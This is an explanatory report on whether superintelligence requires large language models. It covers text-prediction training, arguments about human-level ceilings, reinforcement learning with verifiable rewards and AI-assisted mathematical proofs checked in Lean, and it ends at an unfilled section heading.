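# Must superintelligence be built on large language models? Text prediction, sensory prediction and other designs

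## What counts as a language model, and what would count as an alternative?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that its developers first train to predict the next piece of mostly human-written text, and then usually train further by other methods. LLMs run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the software agents developed from them. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can ever become superintelligent. Some think LLMs lack something that more text and computing power will not supply. They expect superintelligence to come from machines that learn by predicting sensory input, such as sight, sound and touch, or from a design nobody has built yet. Others expect successors of today's LLMs to become superintelligent, or at least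 to do so before any other kind of system does.

A fair part of this dispute is about words. "LLM" can mean a bare text predictor or a whole agent with tools and a memory, and in one common usage "predictive coding" covers both a theory of the brain and ChatGPT. "Superintelligence" has no fixed threshold either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, emphasizes learning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defines ASI as the ability to figure things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains, as distinct from already knowing the answers.

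Many public claims concern only AGI, so the distance between AGI and ASI matters. Showing that language models reach the human level does not show that they go far past it. A definition based on intellectual work also leaves out bodily skill. A system that designed drugs better than any chemist but could not load a dishwasher would still count, so an LLM's clumsiness with physical things is evidence that it can't become superintelligent only if some intellectual work depends on the same understanding of the physical world.

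### How developers make one

A token is the unit that a language model reads and predicts, often a word or part of a word. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which make up the word "echidna". In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, approximated English by looking up in books which word tends to follow which. This method works for pairs of words but fails for longer sequences, because most of them have never occurred. A Google search for "tickled an echidna", for example, found nothing. A good predictor therefore cannot rely on counting alone and has to generalise to sentences outside its data.

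Most current LLMs do this with a transformer, a type of neural network. The transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, a mechanism called attention weighs the earlier tokens by how much they matter to the current one, and the block uses the result to update the current token's list. After the last block, the network uses each list to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

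Training consists of adjusting the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity to be reduced is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of *n* tokens it is

loss = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, given everything before it. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. If the third token comes next, the loss at that spot is −ln 0.89, or about 0.12. If the second comes, it is 2.30, and if the first comes, 4.61, so being confidently wrong is expensive. Over a run of three tokens to which the model had given 0.89, 0.10 and 0.50, the losses add up to 3.11, an average of 1.04 per token. Blind guessing among three tokens would average 1.10, so this model has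 barely earned its keep. The training procedure, gradient descent, then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of text.

The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. If the three tokens really do turn up 1, 10 and 89 per cent of the time in that context, a model that knew those odds exactly would still average 0.38. That floor is the entropy of the text. In practice the loss approaches its floor along a smooth curve, which Williamson gives as

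L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

with N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, L∞ the entropy, and the other letters constants that researchers fit to experiments. Regularities of this form, known as scaling laws, explain much of the spending on LLMs, since a developer can estimate in advance how much a larger model will reduce the loss. They forecast the loss, though, and not which abilities will turn up at a given loss. A low loss can require a lot. Williamson's example is a missing symbol in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook: a reader who follows the geometry can be nearly certain of it, and a reader who only knows what proofs look like can narrow it down to the name of some point.

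This stage produces a base model. Williamson compares it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as likely to insult or lie as the part of the internet it is continuing. Further training makes it useful, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 experts, describes the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a problem and developers reward those that pass an automatic check, a method suited to mathematics and code. Developers have also trained models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. According to the report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later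 training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

Developers have for some time trained language models on pictures and recordings as well as text, by converting them into a form that the same network can process. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Brockman said that ChatGPT's image generation runs on the same GPT architecture as its text, but that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was "a different branch of the tech tree".

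The software around the model lets it search the web, run code, operate a computer and keep notes in a memory file. The file is ordinary text that the system saves and later loads back into the model's input. Because this doesn't change the model's parameters, people disagree about whether such note-taking counts as learning.

Whether a claim about what "LLMs" can or cannot do is true depends on which of these systems the word refers to. Hardly anyone thinks that a base model by itself will become superintelligent. Byrnes uses the word in its broadest sense, which includes images, further training, tools and surrounding software, and predicts that even these systems will fall short. That is a much stronger claim than predicting that a text predictor will fall short. The broad definition can also make the case for LLMs look stronger than it is, because an agent that has practised against a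 proof checker for months owes some of its skill to something other than imitating people.

Researchers disagree about how much of a language model's ability comes from prediction and how much from reinforcement learning. In 2016 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who is now the best-known critic of LLMs, compared machine learning to a cake in which prediction is the bulk, training on labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* says the comparison fits modern language models, but adds that for agents, reinforcement learning may now use more computing than the cherry suggests. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that LLMs' capabilities still come mostly from imitation.

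### Four things under one name

In everyday use, "LLM" covers four choices that developers can make separately. The architecture is the structure of the network. The training objective is the quantity that training tries to reduce or increase. The data are what the network learns from. The schedule is when it learns, usually in one long period before release, after which the parameters stay fixed until the developer trains a new version.

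| Choice | In a typical LLM | The same system with only this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | A state-space model such as Mamba, or a recurrent network such as RWKV, predicts the next token of text |
| Objective | Predict the next token | A text diffusion model, which can itself be a transformer, learns to restore tokens hidden throughout a passage |
| Data | Mostly human-written text | A transformer predicts the next token of video or audio |
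| Schedule | Train, then freeze the parameters | The parameters keep changing while the system is in use |

Of the four, architecture probably matters least to this debate, although it gets much of the attention. One reader's comment under *Foom and Doom 1* observes that several quite different architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without clearly beating it. The commenter infers that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replies that the bottleneck could just as well be the overall approach. Neither reading is settled, but both suggest that the transformer isn't the source of the limit. If such different networks perform about equally well, any limit on them more likely comes from what they share, namely the text and the task of predicting it.

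The main critics also mostly object to how language models are trained. LeCun objects to the data and the objective, while David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, object to the data and the schedule. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they call for agents that learn over a lifetime from the results of their own actions, and they say that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Byrnes goes further and expects a different learning algorithm altogether.

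In this report, an alternative to LLMs is therefore a system trained mainly on something other than predicting human text. A transformer trained on video from a robot's cameras counts as an alternative, even if its code is nearly identical to a language model's, but a Mamba network trained on web pages does not. Any definition will leave some borderline cases, such as a language model whose training data includes a large share of video.

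### World models and predictive coding

People describe the alternatives using the term "world model", which means an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) quotes LeCun's version, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and returns the next state. An agent can plan with such a model by trying out several actions in it, comparing the predicted results and carrying out the best action. Silver and Sutton say the model should also predict the reward. Their example is a health assistant that forecasts how a user's sleep and heart rate would respond to a suggestion before making it.

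Companies use the term "world model" more loosely. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, quoted in Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), distinguishes renderers, which produce convincing pictures of a world, from simulators, which get its physical structure right, and planners, which predict what an agent or robot should do in it. A renderer may produce convincing flames but get the combustion wrong. A language model might also contain a world model, since a network could form one by learning only from text. Experiments are needed to determine whether any has.

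"Predictive coding" is harder to define because people use it in three senses and switch between them. It began as a theory of the brain. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's version, higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas, and the lower areas send back only the errors. The brain uses those errors to quickly correct its current estimate of what is out there, and to slowly adjust its connections so that it predicts better next time.

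The same name also refers to a learning algorithm for artificial networks, in which each layer predicts the activity of another and learning reduces the local errors. The standard method, backpropagation, instead carries error signals from the output back through the entire network. Whether the algorithm is useful in a data centre is a separate question from whether the theory of the brain is true.

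In its loosest sense, predictive coding means any system that learns by predicting its input, which includes LLMs. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) call next-token prediction "a form of predictive coding", and Rao helped to found the theory, so he is unlikely to be misusing the term. For Rao and his colleagues, the important differences are that the brain models they favour connect prediction tightly to action, build complex things out of simpler parts at several levels, and keep a memory of particular episodes, all of which they think language models neglect.

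The claim that "superintelligence will come from predictive coding and not from language models" is therefore ambiguous. It could be about a brain-inspired learning algorithm, but more often it is about sensory-prediction agents, which are trained mainly to predict their future sensory input and can use any learning algorithm. Such an agent could be a transformer trained by backpropagation, so evidence that the brain-inspired algorithm struggles in large networks would tell us very little about whether these agents can succeed. Nor would the success of a video-trained robot be much evidence for the algorithm.

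### Cannot, could and first

People in this debate often make three claims together: that LLMs cannot suffice for superintelligence, that something else could, and that something else will get there first. These claims are logically separate, and people combine them in different ways. Someone might think that language models would get there eventually but that a better design will overtake them. Someone else might think that language models never will and that nothing else is close, so superintelligence is a long way off.

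Whether superintelligence *must* be built on language models is a question about what is possible, so one working example of another route would settle it. Byrnes offers the human brain. Nobody trained it on trillions of tokens, but he points out that humans invented farming, science and rocket ships with one unmodified brain design. He gets from there to superintelligence by adding more neurons, higher speed, and copies that share what they learn. The example shows that another kind of learning can reach the human level, but not that anyone knows how to build it. Also, no single brain did all this from scratch, because people learn a great deal from what others say and write.

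None of that bears on whether language models *could* be enough for superintelligence, just as the existence of birds was not evidence that balloons couldn't fly. To show that LLMs cannot be enough, critics need to argue that some limit will remain however much the models improve. A list of current failures is weak support for that claim, because the next model may succeed where this one failed. Defenders have a simpler task in principle, since a superintelligent language model would settle the question, but until one exists they have to extrapolate.

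Which design arrives *first* depends on rates of progress, money and luck. Language models might also do the research that produces their own replacement, though Byrnes doubts this. In that case, building superintelligence would have required language models, even though the finished system would not be one.

The main positions are these:

- LeCun regards LLMs as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence and wants systems that learn from images, video, sound and other data to predict the consequences of their actions, as Brown University reports.
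- Byrnes expects that no language model, whatever its makers add to it, will reach superintelligence, and that a brain-like algorithm will do so with surprisingly little computing power.
- Silver and Sutton hold that imitating human data probably cannot by itself produce superhuman ability in many important fields and that learning from experience can, though Sutton, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge*, thinks superintelligent agents are several decades away.
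- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks that neural networks trained on prediction will stay unreliable until developers combine them with explicit symbols, rules and models of the world.
- Many people at the leading laboratories expect the present line of systems to suffice, and Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate over text models is over: "it is going to go to AGI".
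- Others expect a hybrid, among them Rao and colleagues, who would add a layered world model and separate networks for choosing actions, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as The Decoder reports, also doubts that language models alone will be enough.

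## Does training on human text limit a model to human ability?

The simplest training-data argument is that a system trained to copy people can't become better than people. Next-token training rewards a model only for giving high probability to what people wrote, and no superhuman being wrote any of it. A perfect learner would give each continuation the probability with which people write it, so its output would look just like human writing, mistakes included. More data and parameters would only make the copy more accurate.

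In one setting, a model trained on human answers provably can't outscore the best person it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers several experts who answer the same questions equally often, and a learner with unlimited data that fits their answers perfectly. The learner's answers follow the average of the experts' answers, so its score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the model scores 60. This result holds for faithful imitation, but Zhang and colleagues go on to escape it by changing how the model picks its answers.

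Roger Dearnaley's *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023) gives a more careful version of this argument. ("FOOM" is slang for a runaway increase in an AI's intelligence.) It treats an LLM as a simulator of whatever produced its training text, which was mostly people. A larger network could simulate cleverer people, but nothing in the training makes it do so, and it may use its capacity for "an exquisitely accurate portrayal of a very average human".

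Dearnaley considers a network big enough to simulate someone with an IQ of 1000, while admitting that the number may not mean much. The network would have no text by such a person to learn from, and very little by anyone above about 160. Dearnaley estimates that it could extrapolate probably to 180, maybe to 200, and, on a generous estimate, to 240. Some of what a smarter mind would do is easy to guess, since it would do the same work faster and with fewer mistakes. It is much harder to guess how it would solve problems that nobody in the data could solve, or what would happen if a whole society of such minds taught one another, and Dearnaley thinks these effects are large.

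To get past 240, the model would need about an internet's worth of new text written at that level. Dearnaley assumes that 2.4 times the intelligence takes at least 2.4 times the parameters, and that the training data must grow in proportion to the parameters, as the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. Each token would also take 2.4 times as much compute to generate. Generating the text would therefore take 2.4 × 2.4, or nearly six, times as much compute as simulating an internet at the ordinary human level. The original internet did not have to be simulated, because people had already written it. The next step up would take even more compute. Some of the simulated authors would be scientists, and someone would have to carry out their experiments in the real world.

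The IQ figures are guesses, and one reader objected that Dearnaley assumes a model improves only by training on internet-like text from cleverer writers. Even if the argument is right, the limit is somewhat above the cleverest human who ever lived, and further progress would be slow and expensive rather than impossible. Dearnaley also grants that a good enough model would write in one pass the kind of text that teams of people spend weeks editing. A postscript exempts mathematics, and perhaps coding, because a program can check the answers and developers can generate good training data automatically.

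### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave the best-known reply in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by its input. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled string that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Suppose the input is a password of eight random lowercase letters. The person who made the page picked the password, computed its hash in a fraction of a second and typed the hash first. A model reading from left to right has to predict the password from the hash. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords, so a model that can only guess has a loss of ln(26⁸), about 26, on that line. A model that could invert the hash would have almost no loss.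 Training therefore rewards an ability that the person who made the page did not have or need.

Predicting ordinary writing can also take more understanding than producing it. A scientist writing a paper's results section only has to report what happened, while a model predicting that section has to work out the results from the methods. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from July 2026, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about doctors who write case notes on a disease that none of them understands. The doctors can record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. To predict the fever reliably from the cough and the patient's work with bats, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

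Yudkowsky's distinction between a predictor and an imitator also changes how to interpret a model's mistakes. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors without being as error-prone herself. Similarly, a model that continues a careless student's essay with a wrong date may have the right date stored in its parameters.

Superhuman text already exists, at least in narrow fields. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, another blog post, gives the example of games between chess engines, which play far better than any person. People put these games on the web, but the engines chose the moves, so a model would predict them better if it played at the engines' level. Records of stock prices are similar, since the people who typed them in could not have predicted them.

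Researchers have tested how well language models predict the results of scientific studies. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark called BrainBench. According to a later paper, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, each item pairs the abstract of a published neuroscience study with a version whose result has been changed, for example from "decreases" to "increases", and the task is to pick the real one. The later paper used 100 items that GPT-4 had altered. The 171 neuroscientists judged three each, and the models were clearly better. Picking between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting a result without being given options, but the experts were given the same options.

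In behavioural science, GPT-4 and human experts were more evenly matched. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, against 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was 0.07. Both models had further training for chat, so this isn't a clean test of text prediction, but GPT-4's ability probably came largely from the text it was trained on.

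### What the objective rewards and what training finds

These arguments show that the training objective has no ceiling at human level, but not that training will take a model past that level. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't learn to factor large numbers from a list of them on the web. One reader of his post noted that almost every task, including chess and computing the digits of pi, leaves room above human ability, so text isn't special in this respect. Another said that whether predicting text is harder than being a person depends on how good the predictions have to be. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is far harder, but no model does that, and a developer can lower the average loss a great deal without the model inverting any hashes.

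Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built small versions of the problem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. In one, a program applies four steps of a simple scrambling rule to a random 32-bit string. The model sees the original string with some bits missing and has to predict the scrambled result. Generating this data takes almost no computation. To predict it well, the model has to infer the missing bits from the part of the result it has already seen. The models learned to do this, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if they were trying every possible combination and ruling out those that didn't fit. There are about a thousand combinations for ten hidden bits and about a million for twenty.

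Another of their experiments went better for the models. A program generated a sequence of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model saw only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence as it went along. The program itself did no estimating. So Yudkowsky is right that a predictor can acquire a skill its source lacked, provided there is a computationally feasible way to do the inference. As far as anyone knows, there is no such method for a well-designed hash function. There may well be one for predicting the course of a disease, and it would be a theory of the disease.

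A model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token. *LLMs and computation complexity* contrasts finishing the phrase "the United States of" with giving the result of applying a hash function 500 times. The model does the same amount of computation for both, which is enough to finish the phrase but far too little for the hashing. Writing out intermediate steps eases this limit because each extra token adds computation. But a base model writes out these steps only where the text it is continuing would include them.

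Even if training gives a base model a superhuman ability, the model might not display it on request. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model trained on many astronomical records that has learned a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks it, "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?", a good predictor would give the astronomers' mistaken figure, because that is what a person would answer. The same model would use the pattern to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", because such a record reports what the telescope showed.

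A base model predicts the text that is likely to follow a prompt, which is an obstacle for anyone who wants to use one to discover new things. A reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* wondered whether a model could produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if the prompt announced that a thoroughly verified proof was about to follow. On the internet, though, such an announcement usually precedes an amateur's wrong proof, so an excellent predictor would probably produce a wrong proof too.

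### Outvoting the teachers

A model can also beat the people it learned from in a much less mysterious way, which is to make fewer of their mistakes.

If three experts each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. That is the sum of the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) and the probability that exactly two are right (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five such experts, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. Voting helps only because the experts make mistakes on different questions. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and get the same 30 per cent of questions wrong, the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

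A language model can hold such a vote without being designed to. If two of the three experts would answer A and one would answer B, a well-trained model gives A a probability of about two-thirds. A setting called temperature controls how the model turns its probabilities into a choice. At temperature 1 it picks each option as often as its probability indicates, so it repeats the minority's mistake a third of the time and averages 70 per cent overall. Lower temperatures make the likelier option even more likely. A split of 60 to 40 becomes 69 to 31 at a temperature of 0.5 and 98 to 2 at 0.1. Close to zero, the model nearly always gives the majority's answer. The proof that an imitator can't beat its best teacher assumes a temperature of 1.

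Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text records of games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. The records gave the models only the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and immediately lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

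At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, and most of it came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players lose mostly through occasional blunders and different players blunder in different positions.

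The third model learned from players rated up to 1500 and stayed at about that level. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players were too alike. In positions that came up often, they found that the stronger group's moves varied less. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player with errors added. The better player knows things that the weaker ones don't, and voting among the weaker ones won't supply that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also say that their result is not evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

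In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a set of connected facts about fictional people and places. They trained language models on text about these facts written by simulated experts, who made errors. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts give the right answer to each question and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common even without a majority.

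They also looked at errors that people share. A majority vote doesn't remove a popular misconception, but a model can still avoid it if the people who know better write more about the subject. In this experiment each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, and with enough experts the model came close to a perfect score, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Real text often meets that condition, but not always. Cunningham observes that a model will answer questions about bugs like an entomologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer, and that GPT-4, asked in 2023 about people born under Virgo, listed their supposed traits as fact.

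### Combining knowledge, and multiplying it

Averaging and specialisation only collect what somebody already knows. Cunningham separates several grades of "superhuman". A model might beat the average person, the best single person, or, on every question, the person best at that question. He thinks imitation can easily achieve the first two. The last would require the model to combine what different people know, spot patterns that people miss, or use knowledge that people act on but can't put into words. In 2023 he could not find a clear-cut question that a language model answered correctly and no human could.

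Combining is the easiest of these to test. One paper might report that a compound blocks an enzyme and another that the enzyme drives a disease, and perhaps nobody has read both. Abreu and colleagues recreated this situation in their fictional world by asking questions that required two facts when no single expert knew both. A model with one billion parameters answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. It got more than 60 per cent right when it wrote out the intermediate step. So imitation allows some combining, but models are bad at it in a single pass, and even the higher score comes from questions with just two links. The researchers add that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

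A model could have other advantages over people without any new insight. If it matched the specialists in every field, it would have a range that no person has. It could also work faster, and in many places at once, because its developer could run as many copies as the available computers allow. A reader of Dearnaley's post imagined people who never die, think 10,000 times faster than we do, copy themselves at will and share everything they learn. Dearnaley agreed that even human-level AI would transform the world if it were cheap and fast.

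*From AGI to ASI* defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts, so a big enough population of human-level copies might qualify even if none of them were cleverer than a person. Dearnaley doubts that numbers would be enough, because some problems are out of reach below a certain level of ability, however many copies work on them. Byrnes's example of humans getting from farming to rocket ships without a redesign of the brain suggests that a fixed level of ability can achieve a great deal. But people got there by learning, with each generation starting from what the last had found, and a base model's parameters don't change after training.

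Human text therefore sets no hard ceiling on a base model. The chess models outplayed every one of their teachers using only next-token training and a change in sampling temperature. But this is little evidence that a base model alone would become superintelligent. The measured improvements come mostly from removing errors and pooling knowledge, and those gains run out, as they did for the chess model whose teachers were too alike. Beyond that point, the model would have to learn things that no writer knew. Its training objective rewards this only occasionally, and sometimes the learning would take a prohibitive amount of computing. By default, the model keeps writing like the people it learned from. But developers also reward models for answers that pass a check, and a model trained this way is no longer learning only to match what people wrote.

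## Can language models go beyond what humans have written?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems and a way to check answers, but nobody has to write out the solutions. The checker can be a very simple program that compares the model's final number with the known answer to a competition problem, runs tests on code, or inspects every step of a formal proof.

In a common version of the method, the checker gives each attempt at a problem a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above average and a failing one is 0.25 below. The training algorithm raises the probability of every token in the passing attempts, in its context, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the failing attempts a third as strongly. The model then tries more problems with its new parameters, and the process repeats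 many times.

Whether an attempt passes depends on the problem, not on what people have written about it. Next-token training would penalise a correct proof that no author would have written that way, but training on whether an attempt passes gives that proof the same reward as the textbook's. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from this kind of signal without any human text, becoming superhuman at chess and Go from the results of its own games.

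But a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information about thousands of tokens, so when an attempt passes by luck, training reinforces its mistakes along with its good steps. When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the parameters don't change. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost certainly learn nothing from trying it eight times. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which raises the suspicion that it only brings out what the model had already learned from human text.

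### New ability or better aim?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion by giving the base models more tries. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

They compared models from several families before and after the training, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, and the base models did better when k was large. To see how this can happen, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one in 30 per cent of attempts and the harder one in 2 per cent. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 95 per cent, but the rate on the harder one, which hardly ever earned a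 reward, falls to zero. With one attempt at each, the trained model averages 47.5 per cent and the base model 16 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model is nearly certain to solve both, while the trained model can still solve only the easier one.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models would sometimes have produced the trained models' lines of reasoning anyway. They concluded that a trained model's reasoning ability comes from its base model and is limited by it. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new reasoning patterns.

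This is good evidence about the models of early 2025, and the narrowing it describes is a disadvantage when a checker could have sifted through a thousand varied attempts. But the word "bounded" is too strong. A base model gives some probability to every string of tokens, including every correct proof that fits in its context, so the bound is meaningful only relative to the number of attempts that are feasible.

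Researchers at Nvidia replied later in 2025 with ProRL, in which they trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base model's abilities, in this case through a curriculum, or a chosen order of training problems.

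Training on easier problems first could make a large difference. Suppose a hard problem needs ten tricks, and the base model manages each of them 1 per cent of the time. If the tricks are independent, it solves the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is too rare for training on that problem alone to work. Suppose instead that it first trains on problems that need only one trick, until it manages each trick 90 per cent of the time. It will then solve the hard problem in 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of attempts. Each stage only strengthened something the model already did occasionally, yet the trained model can solve a problem that its base would almost never solve. This requires someone to supply the easier problems, and every trick has to turn up by chance at least once.

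So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Open problems are a better test of how far such a step-by-step process can go than benchmarks, which can't show this because people had already solved nearly everything on them.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

When a language model finds an existing solution, people can easily mistake it for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom had missed, according to a report that SoylentNews reposted.

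In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts.

*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI produced these results by giving one internal model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to resolve each problem even if it was "open". The successes took an average of three hours' worth of computing each. They fell into 372 families of related results, or roughly one family for every eleven problems tried. The number of problems tried matters because readers need it to judge how often the model succeeds. When OpenAI published ten results in August at under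 $2,000 apiece, Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, but the three withdrawn papers had no Lean version.

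The most startling result concerned the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the spacing of the prime numbers to the points where the zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis says that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that narrowed higher up the complex plane. OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that no zero has a real part beyond a fixed boundary. The blog post *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026) gives the boundary as 7/8 in one manuscript and 11/12 in another. By symmetry, a boundary at 7/8 means that the real parts of the nontrivial zeros lie between 1/8 and 7/8.

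In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Siobhan Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University on the zeta work: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." But this was not one of the single-prompt results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the zeta work departed from the standard procedure and that people edited the write-up. The work also drew on earlier techniques of the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł.

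On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised version for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050.

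### What the Lean checker contributed

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary paper. Claude's plain-language account was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge thought it was too unreadable to post.

Nobody could have checked this work by hand. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. How promising an argument looks has no effect on the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this older, strictly literal kind of computing with the statistical kind that runs Claude. This difference is why Lean is useful for checking Claude's work.

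The communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's library of standard mathematics, certified the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

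A kernel doesn't check whether the theorem at the top of the file is the one people care about. The communities therefore compared Alpöge's statement with the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, and found them identical. This precaution was worth taking. In October, OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and described it as proving part of another Millennium problem. Peter Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the theorem in the released code establishes a weak kind of existence which the official problem explicitly excludes. His objection is to the press release's description of the result, which a proof checker doesn't verify.

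### Who had the ideas, and were they new?

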